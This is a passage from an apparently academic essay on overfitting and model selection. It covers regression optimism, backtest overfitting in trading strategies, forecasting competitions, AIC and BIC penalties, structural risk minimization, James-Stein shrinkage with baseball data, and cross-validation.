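The more important limit concerns the constant. A forecaster who is 99 percent sure that the first new emerald of 2050 will be blue, and then sees a green one, loses log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits, and an unspecified constant can easily be that large. Ebtekar and colleagues respond that people could agree on a common reference computer that keeps the constants small, and could put every language they know into q. But if q contains both Goodman's vocabulary and ours, the green and grue hypotheses are about equally short to state. To favour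 green strongly, the forecaster must already have information that counts against grue, such as the chemistry of beryl, and must interpret it in the ordinary way.

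## Overfitting: why the best fit overstates its own accuracy

Data are usually noisy, and the hypothesis in a family that fits them best tends to do worse on new cases than on the old ones, even if the source of the data is stable and the family contains the true hypothesis. Choosing the best fit causes this, because the lowest training error is usually due partly to luck.

Adjustable parameters allow a hypothesis to fit the noise in the sample, so some of its fit can be due to luck. A good fit can also be due to luck when it comes from a search through many hypotheses, even if none has adjustable parameters, because some will fit the sample well by chance.

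### Parameters that absorb noise

Suppose someone estimates the weight of a stone, μ, from n measurements y₁ to yₙ. Each measurement equals μ plus independent noise with mean 0 and variance σ². The family consists of all constants, and least squares selects the average of the measurements, ȳ. The following identity always holds:

Σ(yᵢ − μ)² = Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² + n(ȳ − μ)²

The left side is the total squared noise, which is nσ² on average. The last term is σ² on average, because the mean of n measurements has variance σ²/n. The squared errors left after the fit therefore sum to (n − 1)σ² on average. Since the last term cannot be negative, the fitted weight always fits the measurements at least as well as the true weight does.

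The same reasoning covers linear regression with k fitted parameters, in which a prediction is a sum of k inputs, each multiplied by an adjustable coefficient. (For a straight line, the inputs are x and the constant 1.) Think of the n outcomes as a single point in a space of n dimensions. The predictions that the family can produce form a flat subset of that space with k dimensions, and least squares selects the point in the subset nearest to the outcomes. If the family contains the truth, the true values also lie in the subset, and Pythagoras's theorem gives

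squared noise = squared residuals + squared distance from the fit to the truth

where the residuals are the differences between the outcomes and the fit. The noise has variance σ² in each of n perpendicular directions. The fit follows it completely in the k directions open to the family and not at all in the others, so on average

nσ² = (n − k)σ² + kσ²

Dividing the first term on the right by n gives the expected training error:

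σ²(1 − k/n)

Now imagine new outcomes at the same inputs. Each has fresh noise with variance σ², and the fit is still off by the noise it absorbed, so the expected error is

σ²(1 + k/n)

The absorbed noise lowers the error on the training outcomes and raises the error on fresh outcomes by the same amount. With 20 points and 10 parameters, the expected errors are 0.5σ² on the training outcomes and 1.5σ² on fresh ones, while the true hypothesis has an expected error of σ² on both. Abu-Mostafa plots the two formulas in a lecture on linear regression. As the number of points grows, the training error rises towards σ² and the error on fresh outcomes falls towards it.

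New cases seldom have exactly the old inputs. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, prove that for least squares, new inputs from the same source never make the expected error smaller, whatever the shape of the truth. If the inputs are Gaussian and the family contains the truth, their result simplifies to an expected error of

σ²(n − 1) / (n − k − 1)

The table gives the expected errors for 20 points, in units of σ².

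| Fitted parameters | Training error | Error at the same inputs | Error at new Gaussian inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.36 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 2.11 |
| 15 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 4.75 |
| 18 | 0.10 | 1.90 | 19.00 |

The last column grows so fast because new inputs can fall where the data provide little information about the right prediction, as x = 5 did for the fourth-degree polynomial in the five-point example. In Rosset and Tibshirani's simulations with heavy-tailed inputs, where extreme values are common, the extra error from new inputs was much larger than the formula implies.

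In the five-point example, the straight line overfit less than it would on an average sample. With σ² at 0.25, two parameters and five points, the expected errors are 0.15 on the old outcomes and 0.35 on new ones, but the line in the example had 0.24 and 0.26. The measurement errors alternated in sign, and a straight line can hardly fit such a pattern. The line fit 4 percent of the squared noise, whereas the average is 40 percent.

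### Optimism

Statisticians call the gap between the expected error on fresh outcomes and the expected training error the *optimism* of a method. For linear regression it is 2σ²k/n. Bradley Efron coined the term and found a formula that applies to any method of fitting, according to the University of Michigan's *Degrees of freedom in (statistical) learning*. The derivation takes one line. Let y be an old outcome, y′ a fresh one at the same input, and ŷ the fitted value. The two outcomes have the same distribution, so when we expand the squares all the terms cancel except the products with ŷ:

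E(y′ − ŷ)² − E(y − ŷ)² = 2E(yŷ) − 2E(y′ŷ) = 2 Cov(y, ŷ)

The last step holds because y′ is independent of ŷ. The covariance measures how closely the fitted value follows its own observation. Averaging over all n points gives the optimism.

Dividing the sum of the covariances by σ² gives the method's *degrees of freedom*, which for linear regression equal k. Degrees of freedom are also defined for methods with no obvious parameters, and *Modeling Basics* (Tibshirani and Wasserman, 2015) gives three examples. A method that repeats every observation as its prediction has n degrees of freedom, and one that always predicts the overall average has 1. A method that averages the j nearest observations has n/j, so it becomes more flexible as j gets smaller.

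### The cost of a larger family

So far the family has contained the truth. If it does not, let B be the average squared distance, at the observed inputs, between the truth and the best member of the family. Both expected errors rise by B:

expected training error = σ² + B − σ²k/n

expected true error = σ² + B + σ²k/n

As shown earlier, the true error is the sum of σ² + B, the error of the best member, and σ²k/n, the error added by estimating that member. Statisticians call B the squared *bias*, which is unrelated to inductive bias, and σ²k/n the *variance*. If we drew many samples and fitted each one, the average of the fits would be the best member, and the variance measures how widely the fits scatter around it.

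The error from estimating parameters lowers the training error instead of raising it, so adding parameters always appears to help. But an extra parameter lowers the expected true error only if it reduces B by more than σ²/n. The following figures, invented for illustration, are for 20 points with σ² = 1, and the values of B assume that three parameters describe the truth fairly well.

| Parameters | B | Cost of estimation | Training error | True error |
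|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 0.05 | 3.95 | 4.05 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 1.70 | 1.90 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.95 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.88 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 1.52 |
| 20 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 2.00 |

Only the family with 20 parameters contains the truth, but the one with three predicts best. The families with three and four parameters predict almost equally well, so choosing the wrong one of those two would hardly matter. Applying the best-fit rule across all the families would select the one with 20 parameters.

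The trade-off also arises in methods with no parameters to count. Suppose someone predicts a house's price from recent sales nearby, and each sale price differs from that house's real value by about £20,000 in either direction. Copying the price of the most similar house carries over all of that noise. Averaging ten sales reduces the noise to about £6,300, but some of the ten houses are less similar. If they are worth £5,000 more on average than the house in question, the typical error is about £8,000. With 100 sales the noise falls to £2,000, but if those houses are worth £15,000 more on average, the typical error rises to about £15,000. Yet copying one sale has a training error of zero, because each house in the records is its own closest match.

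These formulas apply only when there are at least as many points as parameters. Larger families can behave differently.

### The best of many tries

A search can overfit even when none of the hypotheses has an adjustable parameter, as in the example of the thousand islanders and their worthless rules about papayas. The best evidence on how much a search exaggerates comes from finance, because researchers can easily try thousands of trading rules on the same prices. They call a rule's simulated record on past prices a *backtest*. The usual measure of a record is the *Sharpe ratio*, the average return above that of a safe investment divided by the standard deviation of the returns, expressed per year. A higher ratio means more return per unit of risk.

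A worthless trading rule has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but its measured Sharpe ratio over one year is roughly a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Over y years the standard deviation is 1/√y, so over four years it is 0.5. A single worthless rule has only a 0.6 percent chance of a measured Sharpe ratio of 1.25 or more over four years. If a researcher tries 100 independent worthless rules, the chance that at least one reaches 1.25 is 46 percent.

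How high the best score will be depends mainly on N, the number of rules tried. Let M be the highest of N standard normal scores. For any positive number t,

exp(t × E(M)) ≤ E(exp(tM)) ≤ N × exp(t²/2)

The first step holds because the exponential function curves upwards, and the second because the largest of N positive numbers is never more than their sum. Taking logarithms gives

E(M) ≤ ln(N)/t + t/2

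Setting t = √(2 ln N) minimizes the right-hand side and gives E(M) ≤ √(2 ln N). For 100 scores the bound is 3.0, and the actual expected maximum is 2.5. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2013) uses this bound and a closer approximation to calculate how many years of data a search requires.

| Worthless rules tried | Expected best score | Expected best Sharpe ratio over 4 years | Years needed to bring it down to 1 |
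|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 10.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 2.43 | 23.7 |

As N grows, the expected best rises quickly over the first few tries and slowly after that. Bailey and colleagues calculate that someone with five years of data should try no more than 45 independent rules, because beyond that the best of them can be expected to show a Sharpe ratio of 1 even if all are worthless. A rule with only seven yes-or-no settings has 128 versions, though related rules tend to succeed and fail together, so searching among them inflates the best result less than the table suggests.

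An outsider cannot make the correction without knowing N. Bailey and colleagues say researchers who do not report N are like a swindler who emails stock-market forecasts. The swindler predicts a rise to half the recipients and a fall to the other half, then repeats this each month with only those who got the correct forecast. Starting with 102,400 people, after ten months the swindler has 100 who have seen ten correct forecasts in a row and don't know about the other 102,300.

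It is still reasonable to pick the rule with the best record. Suppose the true Sharpe ratios of 100 rules vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, and luck over four years of data adds an error with the same standard deviation. The best measured ratio will be about 1.77. On average, half of any measured ratio is luck, so the chosen rule's true ratio will be about 0.89. That is much better than the zero expected from a rule picked at random, but only half the measured ratio.

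### Rules chosen on random prices

Sun and Lyuu (2022), in *Backtesting Trading Strategies with GAN To Avoid Overfitting*, demonstrate overfitting on 800 days of unpredictable simulated prices. The prices followed a random walk, in which each day's change is independent of everything before it. The trading rules they tested traded once a month and differed in the day of entry, the number of days to hold, the loss at which to exit early, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. They chose the rule with the highest Sharpe ratio over the first 400 days, which was 1.62. The same rule had a Sharpe ratio of about −1.02 over the other 400 days.

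They attribute the rule's fit to a coincidence of dates. If prices happen to rise between the 12th and the 17th of most months in a sample, a search will find the rule that buys on the 12th and sells five days later. In any later month, prices are as likely to fall as to rise between those dates.

Every rule has an expected profit of zero on a random walk, so the loss was bad luck and not a penalty for overfitting. Over 400 trading days, a worthless rule's measured Sharpe ratio has a standard deviation of about 0.8, so a value of −1.02 is unremarkable. Overfitting explains only the fall from 1.62 to about zero.

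Bailey and colleagues ran a similar search over 8,800 combinations of the same four settings, on about four years of simulated prices. The best rule, which bought on the 11th business day of the month and sold four days later, had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A standard test that ignored the search gave a probability below 1 percent that the rule was worthless. According to the table, the best of 100 independent worthless rules would be expected to reach about 1.27 over four years. Many of the 8,800 rules made nearly the same trades, for example by holding for four days instead of five, so the search probably amounted to far fewer than 8,800 independent tries.

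Choosing the rule with the best past record can also lead to losses. Bailey and colleagues simulated trading records that tend to return to a long-run level. The rules with the highest Sharpe ratios in the first half of the data had the lowest in the second half. A rule that has just gained a lot is far above its long-run level and has further to fall, so in markets with this property a good backtest is evidence of future losses.

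### Backtests and the returns that followed

Several studies have compared the backtests of investment products with their live performance. Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez (2016), in *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies*, examined 215 rule-based strategies developed and promoted by investment banks. The median strategy's Sharpe ratio fell by 73 percent between backtest and live trading. LeCompte, in *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products*, gives the medians as 1.20 in the backtests and 0.31 live, for products from 15 banks over 2005 to 2015. Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez also found that more complex strategies tended to have larger falls, as the noise-fitting argument would predict. The 215 strategies were not a random sample, because the researchers chose them from a database of about 3,000 for having enough data, as Mathematical Investor's *Backtest overfitting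 in smart beta investments* (2017) notes.

A much larger study, Liu's *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (2026), complicates the explanation. It followed 1,726 strategies from ten institutions between 2009 and 2025, with returns rescaled to the same level of risk. The average return fell from 4.1 percent in the year before launch to 1.0 percent in the year after (Sharpe ratios of about 0.4 and 0.1). When Liu compared strategies of the same type, such as those that bet on recent trends continuing, a strategy's backtest was nearly useless for predicting its later performance. The backtests had mostly recorded good years for the whole type.

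Strategies launched after an unusually good year for their type did worst. Returns fell over four percentage points more for the fifth of strategies launched in the best conditions than for the fifth launched in the worst. But Liu found no sign that institutions timed launches to individual strategies' peaks. The luck therefore seems to come less from tuning each rule than from launching the kinds of rule that have recently done well, which is also a form of selecting the winner. Liu works for an asset manager, which supplied the data but has no financial interest in the strategies. The sample leaves out strategies that never reached the market, so Liu regards the measured fall as a lower limit.

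The studies of real products cannot rule out causes other than overfitting. Investors may copy a profitable rule until the profit disappears, and markets may change. Liu cites a 2022 study in which Falck, Rej and Thesmar found that returns on published strategies fell by about 43 percent after publication. They attributed most of the fall to overfitting. Simulations can exclude copying and market changes, but their results depend on how closely the simulated search resembles a real one.

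Jacquier, Muhle-Karbe and Mulligan (2025), in *In-Sample and Out-of-Sample Sharpe Ratios for Linear Predictive Models*, isolate the effect of fitted parameters. For a standard way of turning predictions into trades, they show that fitting inflates the average profit in the backtest by

(number of signals × number of assets) / number of periods

which is the number of fitted parameters divided by the number of observations per asset, as in the regression formula. They tested this on the prices of 12 commodities, including copper, coffee and gold, from 1998 to 2023. One model gave each commodity its own coefficient for each of 37 signals, most of them based on past returns, for a total of 444 parameters. Another used three parameters for all the commodities together.

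| Model | Sharpe ratio on the data used for fitting | Sharpe ratio on later data |
|---|---|---|
| 444 parameters | 3.6 | 0.3 |
| 3 parameters | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The larger model looked five times as good as the smaller one but turned out worse, even though the smaller one is probably false, since copper and coffee are unlikely to respond identically to a price trend. Jacquier and colleagues also drew millions of random combinations from 39 published predictors of the US stock market, using data going back to 1926. Again, the share of the backtested Sharpe ratio that remained on new data fell as the number of predictors rose, and it was higher for longer backtests.

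Rej, Seager and Bouchaud (2019), in *How should you discount your backtest PnL?*, model the behaviour of researchers instead. In their model, a researcher has a sound rule but must show the investment committee a Sharpe ratio above some threshold. If the backtest falls short, the researcher tweaks the rule until it passes, and every tweak makes the rule slightly worse in future. Suppose the threshold is 0.7 and the tweaks reduce the true ratio by a tenth. With a long backtest, the backtested ratio will be about 1.6 times the future ratio for a rule whose true ratio was 0.5 before the tweaks, and about 2.6 times for one whose true ratio was 0.3. Rej and colleagues conclude that investors should divide the backtested profits of such rules by about 2. They admit that it is pessimistic to assume no tweak is ever a real improvement, but the assumption is a sensible starting point for anyone who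 cannot tell improvements from luck.

### Forecasting competitions

Business forecasters believed that the model with the best fit to past data would also forecast best until tests on large collections of data changed their minds. *Forecasting in social settings* (Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos, 2020) describes how simple methods that gave more weight to recent observations beat much more sophisticated ones in a 1979 study and in the early M competitions. In these competitions, organisers withhold the latest part of each series, and entrants forecast it from the rest.

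Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2018), in *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods*, measured both the fit and the forecasting accuracy of eight statistical and ten machine-learning methods on 1,045 monthly series, mostly from business and economics, from the M3 competition of 2000. They fitted each method to all but the last 18 months of each series, then forecast those months one step at a time. The fit figures below are mean squared errors relative to the square of the series' average level. The forecast figures are average absolute errors as a percentage of the values involved, so figures can be compared within a column but not between columns.

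| Method | Fit error (%) | Forecast error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Radial basis network | 1.66 | 9.57 |
| Regression tree | 1.74 | 10.28 |
| Long short-term memory network | 1.84 | 11.67 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 2.11 | 8.39 |
| Exponential smoothing, chosen automatically | 2.30 | 7.12 |
| ARIMA | 2.59 | 7.19 |
| Nearest neighbours | 3.30 | 11.49 |
| Latest value, adjusted for season | 3.66 | 8.58 |

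The multilayer perceptron, a basic neural network, fitted past data better than ARIMA, a family of linear formulas based on past values and past errors, but its forecasts were worse. The three methods with the best fit were among the worst forecasters. The nearest-neighbour method, however, fitted badly and forecast almost as badly as any. The best forecasters had a middling fit, which is consistent with the bias-variance trade-off.

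The networks' size helps explain the result. After the test months were removed, each series had between 63 and 108 observations. A perceptron like those in the study, with five inputs and 11 internal units, has 78 parameters. The parameter count is only a rough guide to a network's degrees of freedom, but nearly one parameter per observation leaves plenty of room to fit noise. Makridakis and colleagues also point out that the ARIMA software penalised extra parameters, while the perceptron had no comparable safeguard to stop training before it overfitted.

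The design favoured the perceptron because the researchers compared ten ways of preparing its data by their accuracy on the test months themselves. Even a small search like this tends to make the winner look more accurate than it is. The best of the ten still had a forecast error of 7.96 percent, worse than ARIMA's. But the series were short, and the researchers caution that flexible methods might do better on longer series or where the patterns are not linear.

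Later results supported that warning. In the M4 competition of 2018, which covered 100,000 series, pure machine learning entries did poorly, but the winner combined exponential smoothing with a neural network trained on many series at once. The runner-up used machine learning to weight several simpler forecasts. When Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos tested the runner-up's method on data from earlier competitions, it beat the older methods on almost every measure. In the M5 competition of 2020, which used daily sales of Walmart products, the leading entries used large collections of decision trees and beat the statistical benchmarks. Since then, researchers have trained large networks on huge collections of series, and some of these networks can forecast a new series without being fitted to it.

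The 2018 comparison is therefore not evidence that simple methods forecast better today. The successful complex methods share parameters across thousands of series, so they have far more observations per parameter than a network fitted to 100 months of one series.

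## Correcting for overfitting: penalties, shrinkage and held-out data

The best-fitting model looks more accurate than it is, but statisticians can often estimate by how much. They can subtract that amount before comparing families of models, pull fitted values back from extremes that are probably due to noise, or test each hypothesis on cases that were not used to choose it.

### Akaike's penalty

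In 1973 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike worked out how much to deduct from a log-likelihood. Philosophers know the result mainly through Forster and Sober (1994), in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories*, who put it in terms of a family's *predictive accuracy*. Draw a sample y and find the member of the family with the highest likelihood. Then draw a second sample x from the same source and calculate the log-likelihood of that member on x. The predictive accuracy of the family F is the average result over all such pairs of samples:

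A(F) = E log g(x | θ̂(y))

Here θ̂(y) stands for the parameter values that fit y best, and g is the probability that they give to x.

Nobody can calculate this average without knowing the source. The log-likelihood of the best-fitting member on y itself is too high an estimate, because y was used to choose that member. Akaike showed that it is too high by about k on average, where k is the number of adjustable parameters. The corrected estimate is therefore

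log L − k

For linear regression with Gaussian noise of known variance σ², this follows from the optimism of the fit, which totals 2kσ² over all the outcomes. The log-likelihood is a constant minus the summed squared error divided by 2σ², so the gap in log-likelihood between old and fresh data is 2kσ²/(2σ²) = k. In other problems the result is an approximation. Myrvold and Harper (2002) state the condition for it in *Model Selection, Simplicity, and Scientific Inference*, which is that the best-fitting parameter values must be normally distributed around the ideal ones, as they nearly are in large samples for many kinds of problem.

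The *Akaike information criterion*, or AIC, is this estimate multiplied by −2, which makes lower values better but does not affect the ranking. The table shows the estimate for the five points from the first section, where σ is 0.5, and omits a constant that is the same for every family.

| Family | k | Sum of squared errors | Log-likelihood | Log-likelihood − k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constants | 1 | 11.2 | −22.4 | −23.4 |
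| Straight lines | 2 | 1.2 | −2.4 | −4.4 |
| Parabolas | 3 | 0.91 | −1.83 | −4.83 |
| Cubics | 4 | 0.91 | −1.83 | −5.83 |
| Fourth-degree polynomials | 5 | 0 | 0 | −5 |

The best parabola improves on the best line by 0.57, which is less than the penalty for its extra parameter, so the line ranks first. The lead is small, and Myrvold and Harper warn that an estimate can be right on average and still vary greatly from sample to sample. If the truth is a straight line, a parabola will still rank first whenever it reduces the summed squared error by more than 2σ², which happens in about 16 percent of samples, whatever their size.

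The example also depends on knowing σ. If the observer had to estimate σ from the same five points, the fourth-degree polynomial would fit them exactly, the estimate of σ would be zero, and the likelihood would be infinite. A penalty of a few units could not offset that. Akaike's estimate needs many more observations than parameters.

### A heavier penalty: BIC

The *Bayesian information criterion*, or BIC, deducts (k/2) ln n from the log-likelihood, where k is the number of parameters and n is the number of observations. With 100 observations, it deducts about 2.3 per parameter, while Akaike's criterion deducts 1. BIC has the heavier penalty in any sample of eight or more.

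AIC and BIC have different penalties because they estimate different things. BIC approximates the average likelihood of a family over all its members, whereas AIC concerns only the member that fits best. As data accumulate, the range of values of a parameter that still fit well narrows in proportion to 1/√n. With k parameters, the share of the family that fits well is therefore proportional to (1/√n)ᵏ, so its logarithm is −(k/2) ln n plus a constant. If all the families were equally probable beforehand, the one with the highest average likelihood is the most probable afterwards.

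This reading has a difficulty when one family contains another. Every straight line is a parabola with no curvature, so "the truth is a parabola" can't be less probable than "the truth is a line", whatever the data. One could compare lines only with parabolas that curve, but Forster and Sober objected that this changes the question.

Which penalty chooses better depends on the true relationship. Suppose we must choose between fitting a line and a parabola, and σ is known. The table gives the average error that each policy adds, in units of σ²/n, the average error added by estimating one parameter. The first column gives the true curvature as a multiple of its standard error, the typical error in estimating it.

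| True curvature | Always a line | Always a parabola | AIC | BIC, n = 100 | BIC, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.20 | 1.25 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 1.64 | 2.73 | 3.79 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 1.27 | 2.34 | 5.13 |
| 5 | 25 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.48 |

If there is no curvature, BIC does better than AIC, and its advantage grows with the sample size. BIC wrongly adds a curve about 3 percent of the time with 100 observations and 0.2 percent with 10,000. If the curvature is real but only two or three standard errors from zero, BIC often leaves it out and predicts worse than AIC. AIC's average error never rises above about 1.65 in this problem, but BIC's worst-case average error keeps growing with the sample size.

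*Bridging AIC and BIC* (2015) describes the same division for predicting a series from its own past values. BIC recovers the right family if it is among the candidates, and AIC predicts efficiently if it is not. *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (2009) reports Yuhong Yang's 2005 proof that, in regression, no selection procedure can be sure of finding the true family in the long run and also keep its worst-case error shrinking at the best possible rate. *Modifications of the BIC for order selection in finite mixture models* (2025) extends this conflict to mixtures, which describe a population as a blend of several groups. Yang's result concerns selecting one family. *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (2008) shows that a forecaster who instead averages the families' predictions, and allows for a switch from one family to another as data accumulate, can in some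 cases achieve both goals.

In practice, the candidate families seldom include the exact truth. According to the 2009 survey, efficient prediction is then the only goal with a clear meaning, because there is no true family to find. That makes AIC the better default for forecasting. BIC suits a choice between a few exact theories, one of which is probably right.

### The sub-family problem

Forster and Sober noticed that someone could use their own criterion to bring back the best-fit rule. Suppose the cubic that fits the data best is 5x³ + 6x² + 2x + 7. A new family with this cubic as its only member has no adjustable parameters, so its penalty is zero, and it fits as well as any cubic can. It therefore scores better than the families of lines, parabolas and cubics under both AIC and BIC.

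Forster and Sober answer with an analogy to a kitchen scale. Suppose a cook weighs something, then tosses a coin and adds 10 kilograms for heads or subtracts 10 for tails. The estimate is right on average, but anyone who saw the coin land heads knows that this one is too high. They argue that the score of a small family that lies suspiciously close to the data is too high in the same way.

Fatollahi and Alishahi (2022), in *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection*, think this rules out too much. If a theory had singled out that cubic before anyone collected the data, the close match would be excellent evidence for it. They think the problem is how the family became a candidate, and that every candidate needs a justification independent of the current data.

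They tested this on ten million simulated data sets of 100 points each. When they treated the best-fitting cubic in each data set as a family of its own, its score was too high by an average of 4.0, the penalty for a cubic's four parameters. They then fixed a single cubic in advance and looked only at the data sets whose best-fitting cubic was close to it. The fixed cubic's score was too high by an average of 0.43, but it led the family of cubics by 3.2, so most of the lead was genuine. However, the cubic they fixed was close to the truth, so the simulation covers only the case where a theorist guesses well.

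The requirement also rules out padding the list. AIC and BIC penalize the parameters in a family but not the number of families tried. Suppose an analyst with 100 observations considers adding each of 50 variables separately to a model, and none of them is related to the outcome. If the variables are independent, the chance that at least one improves BIC is about 80 percent, and at least one will almost certainly improve AIC.

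Another objection is that the number of parameters depends on how one writes the family. The family y = (a + b)x has two letters to adjust but contains only the lines through the origin, which y = ax describes with one. This objection is easy to answer, because k in Akaike's theorem is the number of dimensions of the family. The family y = sin(ωx) is a harder case. It has one dimension, but it can pass close to almost any set of points, so a penalty of 1 is far too small. Akaike's theorem does not apply here because the likelihood has a huge number of separate peaks as ω varies, and the best-fitting value may jump from one to another instead of varying in a Gaussian way around an ideal value.

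### Structural risk minimization

Measures of capacity such as the VC dimension do not depend on how someone writes a family down. Vapnik and Chervonenkis used the VC dimension as a penalty in a method they called *structural risk minimization*. The analyst lines up families of growing VC dimension and gives each a weight w, with the weights adding up to no more than 1. After seeing m cases, the analyst chooses the hypothesis with the lowest value of

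Train(h) + c × √( (V + ln(1/w) + ln(1/d)) / m )

where V is the VC dimension of the family that contains h, c is a constant, and d is the accepted chance of failure. The second term is the margin for that family, as in the guarantee for a single family. With probability at least 1 − d, the true error of the chosen hypothesis exceeds that of the best hypothesis in all the families by no more than twice the margin of the family that contains the best one. Unlike Akaike's estimate, this holds for samples of any size and for every source. But nobody knows which family contains the best hypothesis, so nobody can calculate the limit beforehand.

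Norton, in the chapter *Model Selection*, argues that appeals to simplicity stand in for background facts about the subject, and that no general principle of simplicity carries any weight as evidence. Sterkenburg argues in his 2025 paper that a penalty on capacity, which looks like a bet that the truth is simple, makes sense even for someone who has no idea whether it is. He considers 100 nested families with VC dimensions from 1 to 100, and compares applying the best-fit rule to the largest family, which contains all the others, with structural risk minimization using equal weights. The figures below use his formula with d = 0.05.

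| Smallest family that contains the best hypothesis | Margin, compared with the best-fit rule on the largest family |
|---|---|
| VC dimension 1 | 29% |
| VC dimension 25 | 56% |
| VC dimension 50 | 75% |
| VC dimension 100 | 102% |

Someone who uses the penalty gains a lot if an early family is good and loses about 2 percent if none is. The case for the penalty is stronger when the sequence of families is infinite, as with polynomials of every degree, because their union has infinite VC dimension and the plain best-fit rule has no guarantee.

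Sterkenburg admits that this does little to help someone who turned to penalties because the margin for the largest family was too wide to be useful, since the margin is still too wide if the good hypotheses are all in late families. He answers that the analyst can tell from the result whether this has happened. A low training error in an early family is a sign of a low true error, because the margin there is narrow. If the method selects a hypothesis from a late family, or one with a high training error from an early family, that is a sign that the families were badly chosen and that the analyst should try others.

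The argument compares upper limits on error, and Sterkenburg notes that a rule with a higher limit may still do better in a particular case. Like his defence of small families, the argument supports a policy but doesn't show that straight lines are more likely to be true than curves.

### Stein's result and the baseball players

Choosing a smaller family is not the only way to avoid fitting noise. In 1956 Charles Stein proved that the best fit can be a poor choice even when there is only one family and it contains the truth. Suppose someone wants to estimate p unrelated quantities and has one measurement of each, with independent Gaussian noise of variance 1. The best-fit rule takes every measurement at face value, and its total squared error is p on average. Stein showed that if p is at least 3, another rule has a lower expected total error whatever the true values are. He and Willard James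 published a simple one in 1961:

estimate of μᵢ = (1 − (p − 2) / S) × yᵢ

where yᵢ is the measurement of μᵢ and S is the sum of the squared measurements.

The rule works because noise spreads measurements out. Let M be the sum of the squares of the true values. On average S is M + p, since the noise adds 1 for each measurement. If someone knew M, the best single factor by which to multiply all the measurements would be M/(M + p), and the expected total error would fall from p to pM/(M + p). Nobody knows M, but the data provide a rough estimate of this factor. With one or two quantities the estimate is too rough to guarantee an improvement. With three or more, the expected total error of the James-Stein rule is

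p − (p − 2)² × E(1/S)

which is always less than p. If all the true values are zero, it is 2, however many quantities there are. If they are very far from zero, the gain almost vanishes.

Bradley Efron and Carl Morris made the result famous in the 1970s with data on 18 baseball players. They used each player's batting average (the proportion of attempts that produced a hit) over his first 45 attempts in the 1970 season to predict his average over the rest of the season. Their version of the rule pulls each player's average towards the group average, which was .265. This version needs at least four quantities because it also has to estimate the group average. On these data, the rule kept about 21 percent of each player's distance from .265.

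| Player | First 45 attempts | Shrunken estimate | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roberto Clemente | .400 | .294 | .346 |
| Frank Robinson | .378 | .289 | .298 |
| Ron Swoboda | .244 | .261 | .230 |
| Thurman Munson | .178 | .247 | .316 |

The best-fit estimates had a total squared error of .077, compared with .022 for the shrunken estimates, which were closer for 16 of the 18 players. The shrinkage was strong because the differences between the players' early averages were mostly luck. Chance alone would give 45-attempt averages a standard deviation of about .066, and the observed standard deviation was .070.

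Stein's guarantee covers only the total error. The rule made the prediction for Swoboda worse, and it pulled Clemente's down much too far, though the result was still slightly closer to the truth than his .400. Someone interested only in Clemente should have used the common knowledge that he had been one of the best hitters in baseball for years. The theorem holds even if the quantities are unrelated, so one could shrink a batting average, a rainfall figure and a share price together. But the gain is large only if the true values lie near the point the rule pulls them towards, as the averages of professional players do.

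Statisticians use the same idea in regression. *Ridge regression*, for example, minimizes the sum of squared errors plus a multiple of the sum of the squared coefficients. This shrinks the coefficients without removing any of them, so a large family of models can give predictions as stable as those of a small one. Statisticians usually choose the multiple by trying several values and keeping the one that predicts best on data not used in the fit.

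### Held-out data and cross-validation

The held-out method requires no theory of the noise and no count of parameters. The analyst sets aside a random part of the data, fits a hypothesis to the rest, and then measures its average loss on the held-out part. The analyst can search any number of hypotheses while fitting. The final one is chosen without using the held-out cases, so Hoeffding's narrow margin for a single hypothesis applies.

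The guarantee covers one test of one hypothesis. If the analyst tests ten fitted hypotheses on the same cases and keeps the best, the wider margin for a family of ten applies, and its score will tend to be slightly too good. Analysts therefore often divide their data into a training set for fitting, a validation set for choosing among the fitted hypotheses, and a test set used once at the end.

Holding data out is expensive when data are scarce. *Cross-validation* reduces the waste by letting every case serve in turn as held-out data. In the leave-one-out version, the analyst removes one case, fits the family to the others, predicts the missing case, and repeats this for every case. Applied to the five points, the procedure gives the following average squared errors:

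| Family | Average training error | Leave-one-out error |
|---|---|---|
| Constants | 2.24 | 3.50 |
| Straight lines | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| Parabolas | 0.18 | 0.97 |
| Cubics | 0.18 | 27.6 |

The line again has the lowest leave-one-out error. The cubic passes exactly through any four of the points, but its prediction is off by 8 when the missing point is at one end. Fourth-degree polynomials can't be tested this way because four points can't determine five coefficients. Each fit uses only four points, so the leave-one-out error is a very rough estimate, and for the line it is well above the true error of 0.26.

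In large samples, leave-one-out cross-validation and AIC choose the same family of models in a wide class of problems. Belot, in *Sober as a Judge*, uses this against the claim that simplicity is evidence. Sober argues that simplicity matters to prediction because AIC is a good method and counts parameters. Belot replies that cross-validation, which does not count parameters, is then an equally good method, so the same reasoning would show that simplicity is irrelevant. He adds that doing well in the limit is too weak a test of a method, as it was when Reichenbach used it to defend the straight rule.

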